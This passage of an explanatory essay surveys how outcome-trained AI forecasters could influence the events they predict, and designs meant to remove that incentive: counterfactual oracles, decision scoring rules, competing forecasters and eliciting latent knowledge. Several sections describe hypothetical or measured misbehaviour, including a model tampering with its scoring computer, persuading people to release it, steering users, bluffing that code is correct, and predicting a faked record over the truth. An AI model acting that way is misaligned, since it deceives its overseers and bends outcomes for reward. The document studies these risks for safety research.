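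Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Brier version on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. It answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.03, while a model rewarded only for correct answers got 63.0% right, with a calibration error of 0.37. The Brier-trained model evidently did not learn to fail on purpose. But OpenForecaster, trained with the same reward, often answered "Unknown", so a proof about the best possible behaviour does not guarantee that training will produce that behaviour.

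A developer can also train a model to be easier to predict. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, so that forecasts of its failures became more accurate. The training lowered the forecast error in all ten runs, each with a different random seed, even when the forecast was fitted on some types of prompt and tested on others. Predictable failures are easier to prepare for, and here the developers wanted the change. The result also confirms that training can make a forecast more accurate by changing the event being forecast.

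The predicted event can also change unintentionally. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports an attempt to teach language models to predict their own behaviour by fine-tuning them on records of it. Their predictions improved in a narrow range of cases, but the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The records therefore no longer matched the models' behaviour, and collecting new records and training again might change it once more.

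In these experiments, the models affected events through their own answers and actions. A model that forecasts bank runs could affect them only through readers who act on its forecasts. To test whether outcome training teaches a language model to influence events this way, researchers would need to let real or simulated readers act on its forecasts during training, then check whether the forecasts shifted from the true probabilities towards values that made the events easier to predict.

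## Designs that remove the reward for influence

A forecast that nobody reads can't start a bank run, so a model scored only on unread forecasts gets no reward for influencing depositors. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) turned this idea into a design called the *counterfactual oracle*, where an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions.

The model gives its answer, and a random draw then decides what happens to it. Usually the developer shuts the model down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, perhaps 1% of the time, a program hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*. The reward is

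reward = *I* × *S*(*p*, *y*)

where *I* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not, and *S* is a proper scoring rule that compares the forecast *p* with the outcome *y*. An answer that people read earns zero whatever it causes. An erased answer can't cause anything, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty again. The best forecast is the chance of the event given that nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the chance of a run on the newspaper's bank is 20% when no forecast appears, the developer erases 1% of answers, and the reward is minus the Brier score. A forecast of 20% has an expected reward of 0.01 × −0.16, or −0.0016. A forecast that a run is certain, which scores best when readers react to it, now has an expected reward of 0.01 × −0.80, or −0.008.

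Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a more alarming case, in which the model is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the model from the computer that confines it. Even that answer gets no reward under their scheme, because the model's episode ends before anyone reads it.

They also trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company's profit was a fixed number between 0 and 25. If investors and customers did read it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but never on the forecasts people read. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come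 true, but the training does not reward the network for finding it.

### What erasure costs

If the developer erases 1% of answers, 10,000 questions give about 100 labels. It takes about 340 scored answers to tell a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 60%, so the developer would have to ask about 34,000 questions. FutureWorld, which asks 500 questions a day, would get about five scored answers a day, and fewer after excluding those whose outcomes arrive late.

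The developer also knows the outcomes of the other 9,900 questions, but training on them would bring back the reward for influence. Erasing half of the answers would give 5,000 labels and leave people without half of the forecasts they asked for. Scoring several questions together, which Armstrong and O'Rourke allow, doesn't give more labels per hidden answer, because each erasure then hides several answers. The developer could hide fewer answers by getting most of the labels from past events, which a forecast can't change either, and using erasures to keep the model up to date.

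An erasure has to be complete. If the model's one warning of a flood falls in the erased 1%, people must not read it or ask a second model the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that the first model might anticipate the second one's answer, and would then forecast a world in which people had read that answer. The outcome also has to be observable after an erasure. For example, the answer to "Will this medical treatment work?" is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer was erased.

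The most serious drawback is that the model forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the intensive care unit from the previous section, extra care cuts the risk of death for one type of patient from 90% to 20%. If doctors give extra care only after a high forecast, these patients don't get it when the forecast is erased, and the model learns to forecast 90%. That forecast usefully alerts doctors to the danger, but it doesn't show them that extra care would bring the risk down to 20%, or that it would help at all. Similarly, a model asked about a flood can forecast how many people would die without its warning, but not how many the warning would save. Someone also has to go without the extra care or the warning each time the model learns.

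People's beliefs still affect the labels. Depositors who never see the erased forecast may run on the bank because of a rumour, and the model should predict that run. The design removes only the forecast's effect on their beliefs.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the model to a short list of answers that the developer considers safe. The model can't write a long and persuasive message, but it could still cause the bank run, since "a run is likely" could easily be on the list. They therefore recommend the design for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

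### Ordinary training on randomly chosen questions

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the design is a form of supervised learning in which each erased answer is a training example. The developer keeps the answer in a protected place, records the outcome independently of it, and adjusts the model to bring the two closer. Training never stops, so the model can adapt as the world changes.

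Unusually, the developer picks the training examples at random after the model has answered. If the model can't predict which examples will be picked, the questions it trains on can't differ systematically from the ones people use. Dai takes this point from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had described a similar scheme. Training on past events lacks this guarantee. The guarantee also covers only typical behaviour, since a hundred scored answers will probably not include a fault that appears once in 10,000.

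One objection is that when one model's answer is erased, people can still read the others'. A commenter on Dai's post imagines several groups each building a counterfactual oracle, for example to predict the stock market, and making their random draws separately. If two newspapers each erase 1% of their forecasts about the bank, both forecasts are erased only once in 10,000 questions. When one paper erases its forecast, depositors can still read the other's 99% of the time. Each model therefore learns to predict a world influenced by a rival that was trained in much the same way. Neither model is rewarded for exaggerating, but together they could settle on a self-confirming forecast of 90%, much as repeated retraining can. The papers could avoid this by sharing a single random draw, if they were willing to cooperate.

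The other main objection is about what the model learns to aim for. Dai first wrote that self-confirming forecasts could not happen under this design, but changed his mind after an exchange in the comments. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the computer storing the answer and calculating the score is a physical machine, which a capable model might find a way to tamper with. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps, doesn't push the model towards tampering. The danger would have to come from an aim the model had picked up in some other way.

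Dai then described two models, one that aims for a small difference between its answer and the true outcome, and one that aims for a small number in the scoring computer. They behave identically as long as neither has a chance to tamper, so the developer can't tell from their scores which one they have. He added that even the first model might try to change the outcome to match its answer. The developer needs a model that tries to be accurate while acting as if it had no influence, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

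A model might also care about its scores on later questions. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought this quite plausible even if the training method never rewards it, because a model with longer-term aims may be simpler or easier to find through training. Such a model could use a published forecast to bring down the bank this week, which would make next week's questions about the bank easy. With 1% of answers erased, calling a run certain lowers the model's expected reward on the current question by only 0.0064.

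Dai doubted that training on one question at a time would produce such a model, since each update should favour doing well on the current question. Christiano agreed that most algorithms in use roughly optimise the reward within an episode. Nobody in the discussion had experimental evidence, so the discussion establishes only that a model could score well on erased answers and still have the problem.

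Dai also worries that a hostile group may control the recorded outcomes by the time a question resolves. A model that predicts this will score best by giving whatever answer the group will record. The token holders who ruled on Zelensky's suit had this kind of control over a much smaller matter.

### A forecast for each action

Doctors would get more use from two forecasts, one of the risk of death with extra care and one of the risk without it. Hudson points out that a forecast affects the outcome only through what people do in response. If the forecast already specifies the response, publishing it can't make it more or less accurate.

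The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* on this principle. An organisation opens a separate prediction market for each action it might take, chooses the action with the best price, and cancels all bets in the other markets. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market prices imply a 60% chance of finishing a project on time with developer A and an 80% chance with developer B. An expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If she is honest, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve B's price. If she pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, and she collects a reward for correcting A's price. She loses nothing on her false forecast about B, because nobody will find out how B would have done.

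The problem doesn't depend on there being a market. In an example that Hudson takes from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, a decision maker asks one forecaster about two actions. The good result has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. The decision maker takes whichever action looks better, and the forecaster receives the log score for that action, where higher is better:

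| Forecast for action 1 | Forecast for action 2 | Action taken | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | 1 | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% (honest) | 2 | −0.562 |

The forecaster gains by understating the chance of a good result from action 1, because a result with a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin flip. The same reward for predictability favoured the bank run, but here the false forecast can't be checked against an outcome, because action 1 is never taken. The forecast that is scored is honest. The decision maker ends up with half the chance of a good result.

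Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study asymmetric rules that reward a single expert according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, which gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action. But someone then has to put a value on every outcome, so the reward again depends on human judgment, now about what is good rather than what is true. Hudson adds that such a reward can fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's values or her ability to report them.

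### Taking every action sometimes

Chen and colleagues keep the reward free of values but require the decision maker to act partly at random. Every action must have some chance, and the forecaster's score on the chosen action is divided by that chance:

score = *s*(*p*, *y*) / *d*

Here *s* is an ordinary proper scoring rule, *p* is the forecast for the chosen action, and *d* is the probability with which the decision maker chose that action. An action with a 10% chance of being chosen is scored one time in ten on average, but its score is multiplied by ten. These effects cancel, so the forecaster's expected total is the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, regardless of how likely each was to be chosen.

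In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest forecaster now expects a total score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Lowering the forecast for action 1 to 20% reduces the expected score for that action to −0.916 and the total to −1.479. The lower forecast may still make action 2 more likely to be chosen, but the forecaster no longer benefits from that.

Chen and colleagues prove that a strict incentive for honesty in every forecast requires some randomness in which action is taken. If an action has no chance of being taken, a forecaster's beliefs about it can't affect her expected score, so no rule can give her a reason to reveal them. They also show that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the smallest chance of any action being taken shrinks. If an action has a 1% chance, one unlucky outcome from it counts a hundredfold, which would make the training signal very noisy.

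The bigger difficulty is carrying out the bad actions. If the hospital withheld extra care from 1% of its high-risk patients, ten in every 1,000 would go without it. The hospital would gain ten labels, but about nine of those patients would die instead of two. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to hire the slower developer now and then is "simply not credible", and think that decision markets probably need a more believable mechanism before anyone can use them.

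### Two forecasters with opposite scores

Hudson avoids deliberately bad actions by asking two forecasters about every action and giving each one its own score minus the other's:

score of A = *s*(*p*_A, *y*) − *s*(*p*_B, *y*)

Both terms are for the action the decision maker took, and the two scores always add up to zero. If an action has a more predictable result, both forecasters can predict it more easily, so the advantage cancels. Subtracting the group average in GRPO discourages influence in a similar way.

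The decision maker also needs a rule for disagreements. In what Hudson calls an *optimistic* rule, she believes the more favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. These are the expected scores in Othman and Sandholm's example if both forecasters are honest about action 2:

| A's forecast for action 1 | B's forecast for action 1 | Action taken | A's score | B's score |
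|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20% | 20% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A gains nothing by being the only one to understate action 1's chances. If both predictors understate them, the decision maker takes the wrong action, but either predictor can then switch to the honest 50%, which leads the decision maker to choose action 1 again and gains that predictor 0.223 at the other's expense.

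Hudson's proof generalises this. A forecaster who reports the truth can't expect a score below zero, because no other report has a better expected score under a proper rule. Since the scores add up to zero, neither forecaster can expect more than zero when both are doing their best. If the decision maker takes a bad action because one forecaster has overrated it, the other can report the truth about that action without changing the choice, and expect to score more than zero. If one forecaster underrates the best action, the other can report the truth, which makes the decision maker take it, and again expect more than zero. So neither situation can occur when both forecasters are doing their best, which means the decision maker takes the best action and both forecasters are honest about it.

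Adding a second forecaster changes the incentives in the hospital example. A single forecaster gets an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.09 if patients go without extra care and 0.16 if they receive it, because a 90% risk of death is easier to predict than a 20% one. It does best by claiming that the risk with extra care is above 90%, so that the hospital withholds the care. If an honest rival forecasts 20%, the hospital provides the care, and a forecaster who claimed 95% would have an expected Brier score of 0.72 against the rival's 0.16.

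Hudson also proves that subtracting rivals' scores is essentially the only symmetric method that works. A training method is therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts unless it was designed to.

Some influence remains unless the actions are described in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what she would order. A pessimistic forecast might come true by leading her to order a cheap dish. Adding every dish makes the list of actions very long, but she can compare one half of the list with the other and keep halving it, so ten comparisons are enough to choose among 1,024 meals.

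### Training against a copy

Hudson tested the method in the same eight-action simulation in which a network had learned to steer its user. In one version, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts that competed with each other. In both versions, the network's forecasts became more accurate for all eight actions, and the user's results kept improving.

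A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy removed the steering about as well as ignoring the forecast's influence during training, which is what training on past events does. This was expected, because the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked faster and left the network more accurate. Hudson suspects that disagreement helps because the more accurate forecaster then gains if the user takes the action they disagree about. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of forecasters and the way the user combined their forecasts. But the user was a formula and the outcomes came from a randomly generated network, so the experiments provide little evidence about language models advising real people.

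### When one forecaster knows more

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that one hospital forecaster knows nothing and always answers 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 every time. The informed forecaster beats it by 0.09 if patients get extra care and by 0.16 if they don't, so it prefers that the hospital withhold extra care. Averaging the two forecasts also works when both forecasters know the truth, but here it lets the informed forecaster bring about the decision it prefers. The informed forecaster claims that death is certain with extra care and honestly forecasts a 90% chance of death without it. The averages are then 75% and 70%, so the hospital withholds the extra care.

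Hudson considers the assumption less worrying when the forecasters are two copies of one model, since their knowledge is then nearly equal. But the copies also share mistakes. If both wrongly believe that extra care is useless, neither can gain by correcting the other. The proof also assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed. If a model instead expects its copy to give the same answer, the scoring gives it no reason to be honest, because identical answers always score zero, whether true or false.

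Competition for accuracy also can't cancel a forecaster's interest in the decision itself. A forecaster that earns a commission on the treatment may accept a worse score to sell it. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) show that nobody can guarantee truthful reports from forecasters with such private interests. The decision maker can reduce the manipulation by spending more on rewards or by letting the reports influence the decision less. Wüthrich and colleagues find that quadratic scoring rules, which include the Brier score, minimize the worst possible manipulation.

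Even two equally informed and disinterested forecasters have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that the decision maker doesn't take. They gain nothing by lying about these actions, but small errors aren't penalised either. A very large error is risky because the rival could make that action look attractive, get the decision maker to take it and win the difference in their scores. Hudson proposes randomising, as Chen and colleagues do, but only among actions that the decision maker would accept anyway. A hospital that is unsure which of two drugs is better could choose between them at random and get honest forecasts for both. But if the hospital would never withhold extra care, forecasts of what would happen without that care are never scored.

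## Questions that never resolve

If a hospital never withholds extra care, it can't check a forecast of what would happen without that care. Many of the questions people ask AI systems also can't be checked against an outcome. No later event will settle why a war began. Whether a plan is wise depends partly on how the alternatives would have turned out and partly on what people value. Whether a computer program contains a hidden fault has a definite answer, but nobody may ever learn it. Forecasting questions are different because they eventually have an answer "by their nature", as Levy's thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* puts it.

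Training on observed outcomes rewards a model only for its answers to questions that resolve, so it never checks the model's answers to other questions. A developer could still reasonably hope that a model trained on forecasting questions becomes truthful about everything else, since weighing evidence and admitting doubt are useful for both kinds of question.

### What carries over from forecasting

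The best-known evidence of transfer comes from OpenForecaster, the model trained on questions made from old news. Chandak and colleagues tested it without news articles on three standard benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). Its calibration improved on all three, although it had trained only on forecasts. They suggest using the improved calibration to reduce made-up answers, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer whose stated probability is below 10%.

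This shows that calibration can carry over from future events to established facts. But researchers could measure the improvement only because all three benchmarks have answer keys. A model can also become better calibrated just by becoming less confident, without getting any more answers right.

A newer experiment separates better calibration from better knowledge. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues trained models to judge 96,000 biological hypotheses from earlier experimental results. The hypotheses concerned how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. A held-out experimental result settled each hypothesis. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training, could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, but their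 Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time. The best trained model scored 0.177.

To test transfer, Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of the fields and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance, measured by Brier score, on drug effects but only 26% on genetic variants. Calibration carried over to the new field, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. The calibration result may overstate how much transferred, because half of the hypotheses in every field were true. A model that learned to keep its forecasts centred on 50% would therefore have been about right in the third field too.

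Transfer can be weak even between sets of news questions. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, another model trained on the OpenForesight questions. On the usual test questions, the model stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one about 76% of the time. On questions from Al Jazeera, this fell to 59%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the calibration error rose from 0.093 to 0.178. The results in *FutureWorld* (2026) are more encouraging. Its models trained only on yes-or-no questions but also improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones, though all of those questions resolved within about a day.

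Sarfati and colleagues also studied why the model made particular forecasts, which no outcome can settle. They removed news articles from the model's instructions one at a time and checked how much its forecasts and written reasoning changed. In 460 cases, removing one article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally would between two attempts at the same question. They measured changes in reasoning mostly by word overlap, which could miss a subtle revision. Still, one would expect this result when the reward depends on the forecast and not on whether the explanation is true. A model trained this way might predict wars well and still give unreliable reasons for its predictions.

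### Consistent answers can be wrong

A program can check a model's answers for consistency without waiting for any outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a model that puts both the Democrats' and the Republicans' chances of winning the 2024 presidential election at 60%. A trader could sell the model a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out no more than a dollar. One measure of inconsistency is based on such guaranteed profits, and another on a statistical test.

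Training made OpenForecaster's forecasts for dates up to 2028 only slightly more consistent on ten checks of this kind, by an average of 15% on the first measure and 4% on the second. These figures come from the developers' forum post, *OpenForecaster*, and match the paper's appendix, but the paper's main text gives larger ones.

The averages combine checks with very different results. On the first measure, inconsistencies fell by 75% in the check comparing the chance of two events both happening with the chance of each. They rose by 46% in the check comparing the chance of an event happening with the chance of it not happening. The forum post's table leaves out three of the ten checks. Results on one of these, which covers the chance that at least one of two events happens, got 28% worse on the second measure.

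Even perfect consistency would not make the answers true. A model could answer every question about a war according to one detailed but false history without contradicting itself. Consistency tends to go with accuracy on forecasting questions, so it is useful evidence while people wait for 2028. But researchers established that link by comparing forecasts with outcomes, and they can't do the same for questions that have no outcomes.

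### When a test can confirm only one answer

One failed test proves that a program contains a fault, but no number of passed tests proves that it doesn't. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when a developer rewards both "fault" and "no fault" answers anyway.

They asked language models whether short Python functions were correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function failed. It earned a reward *r* if a program confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise. A model that answered "correct" always earned *b*, because the reward had no way to check that answer. Suppose the function is buggy and the model has a chance *p* of finding an input that shows it. Looking for the fault then has an expected reward of *p* × *r*, while bluffing that the function is correct earns *b* for certain. Honesty pays only if

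*p* × *r* > *b*

One of the models found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts. If *r* is 1, that model does better by looking for the fault when *b* is 0.5 and by bluffing when *b* is 0.9. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. When *p* × *r* was greater than *b*, no training run ended with the model bluffing most of the time. When it was smaller, many runs did, although some models' fault-finding improved quickly enough that they stayed honest.

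Rewarding models much more for finding faults had the opposite drawback. When *p* × *r* was three times *b*, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The developer therefore has to decide how much to reward an uncheckable answer, and that decision affects how readily the model declares a program sound.

The developer could instead ask whether anyone will report a fault within a year. That question resolves, but its answer depends on how hard people look for faults. It will probably resolve as No for a faulty program that nobody uses, and the model will learn to predict No for similar programs.

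In one of the logic-puzzle settings, Bottman and Oblomkov also examined models that had learned to bluff. Before training, they had fitted a simple statistical readout to detect the right answer from the model's internal activity. The readout still worked after the model had stopped giving that answer, so training had changed the model's answers without erasing its ability to work out the right one.

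### The diamond and the record

A model can therefore have information that its answers don't reveal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some of the system's plans are too complicated for people to follow, and they can't tell from the footage whether the diamond is safe or a thief has put a fake screen in front of the camera. If there is a screen, the system must have detected it to predict the footage correctly. The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still in the vault.

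They train a part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer such questions, using simple cases in which people know what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The *direct translator* answers from what the system has inferred about the diamond. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both give the same answers in every training case that people judge correctly, so they score equally on those cases. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

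An outcome target replaces the person's label with a record of what happened, but the problem remains. Suppose the question is "Will the diamond be in the vault at midnight?" and a program resolves it from the midnight footage. The answerer can learn to predict where the diamond will be, or it can learn to predict what the record will show:

| Diamond at midnight | Record | Recorded answer | Answer based on the diamond | Answer based on the record |
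|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Wrong | No | Yes | No |
| Gone | Right | No | No | No |
| Gone | Wrong | Yes | No | Yes |

An answer that reports the truth and one that predicts the record differ only when the record is wrong, and then the one that predicts the record earns more reward. Suppose thieves take the diamond on 10 nights out of 100 and hide two of the thefts with a fake screen, and the record is right on the other 98 nights. An answerer that always knows and reports where the diamond is will be marked wrong on two nights, for an average Brier score of 0.02. One that predicts the record gets a perfect score of 0. Removing every question with a known error would take away this advantage, but the developer couldn't tell from the remaining questions which of the two the model had learned.

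People sometimes discover a deception later, for example when the fake screen rips. If the developer then corrects the label, an answerer that had predicted the midnight footage loses reward. But an answerer that predicts the record as it will stand after all corrections still scores perfectly, even though it reports only the thefts that people eventually discover and denies the rest.

This scenario is hypothetical, and most records of ordinary events are right, so an answerer that predicts the record would usually give the true answer. There is some evidence, though, that outcome training does not teach a model to distrust what it reads. Sarfati and colleagues had another model write one misleading article for each of 489 forecasting questions and added it to the real news. On 81% of the questions, Eternis-Forecaster changed its forecast in line with the false article and openly cited it.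 On about 15%, it mentioned the article but did not follow it. The experiment put false articles in the model's evidence, not its training target, so it doesn't show that the model had learned to predict records. Training on genuine news may have given the model little incentive to discount false articles.

### Checking the vault by another route

The owners could open the vault on randomly chosen nights and look. Suppose they inspect 20% of nights, correct the record when they find a theft, and train on every night. A theft hidden by a screen then has a 20% chance of resolving as No. An answerer that recognises such a theft but can't tell whether an inspection will follow gets its best expected score by saying there is a 20% chance that the diamond is gone. If the owners instead train only on the nights they inspected, the labels are all correct and the best answer is that the diamond is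 gone. As with the counterfactual oracle, they get reliable labels by discarding most of their data.

Christiano and colleagues consider a different check, in which a trusted person secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and this person exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three other flaws will miss the tampering, so a reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer and lose reward. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all hundred flaws would pass this test and still fail to report an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

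Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal that uses pairs of imagined situations with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so the developer can reward reporters whose answers differ. Answers that differ can still be wrong, since a reporter could get both backwards.

Independent checks can help with some historical questions. A developer could ask a model to judge, using only evidence from the time, whether a government knew that its ally was about to attack, and then score the answer against secret papers released 30 years later. This would reward the model for recognizing a false official denial, if the papers are accurate and complete. But no archive can settle how much of the blame for the war belongs to that government and how much to its rivals.

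### Relying on the simpler rule

Another reply is that training may favour an honest reporter because it is simpler. The direct translator only has to find where the system represents the diamond, while the human simulator has to model everything a person would infer from the footage. A developer could strengthen this preference by penalising complicated reporters. The same reasoning seems to apply to training on outcomes, since predicting a record requires knowing both the event and how people record it.

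Christiano and colleagues doubt that this always works. If the system represents the vault as a vast number of atoms, translating that into a statement about a diamond could be more complicated than imitating a person. They also consider penalising slow reporters. A direct translator can answer as soon as the system has computed that a thief took the diamond, while a human simulator must also compute whether anyone will notice. This penalty can fail if a thief first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can detect it. The reporter can then predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can predict whether the theft will happen, so the dishonest answer is quicker.

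They also propose comparing the reporter's answers across many similar situations, which might expose a reporter that mentions tampering only when people could notice it. However, they suspect that some dishonest reporter could always pass such checks, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth.

These counterexamples show that simplicity can't guarantee honesty, but they don't show that it would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can imagine a plausible failure, however unlikely, because they want one that will still work for systems much more capable than people. A more ordinary reason for doubt is that language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, so they may already be better at predicting a record than at working out whether it is true.

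### Predicting the future consensus

Levy suggests that for questions with no outcome of their own, the model would predict the consensus people will eventually reach, or whether a user who follows its advice will later be glad they did. He has included personal questions such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" in his training data. He argues that current training aims for nothing better than repeating today's experts or pleasing the user.

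In its simplest form, the reward for a question about a disputed claim would be

reward = −(*p* − *c*)²

where *p* is the model's answer and *c* is the share of experts who accept the claim at some future date. This has the same form as the reward for agreeing with a rater, except that the model has to match what people will believe later instead of what they believe now.

The delay can make later expert consensus a much better target than current opinion. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A rater relying on expert opinion in 1930 would have marked it wrong, but a model that had to predict the consensus of 1970 would have scored higher by accepting it. The method is most promising where decisive evidence is likely to arrive, as it did for Wegener's idea.

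But the developer has to choose the date. A model predicting the consensus of 1940 would have received more reward for rejecting the idea. Short delays are practical for training, but expert opinion seldom changes much in a year. If it reverses on two of 100 disputed claims, a model that repeats today's consensus is still right about 98 of them, so it would get nearly all of the reward while learning almost nothing about when experts are wrong.

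Waiting doesn't help with some questions. Historians may never agree on why a war began, or may agree only because the documents that would have divided them no longer exist. If nobody ever discovers the fake screen, the future consensus will be that the diamond is safe. Asking users whether they regret a decision has a similar limit. Someone who took a job on the model's advice can say whether she is glad, but she can't compare her life with the one she would have had otherwise, and people often come to like what they chose.

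The model's answers could also shape the consensus it has to predict. If historians consult it about the war, its explanation may become the accepted one, and the model would earn a high reward for that reason. To prevent this with a counterfactual oracle, the developer would have to hide some of the answers from every historian until a consensus had formed, which could take decades.
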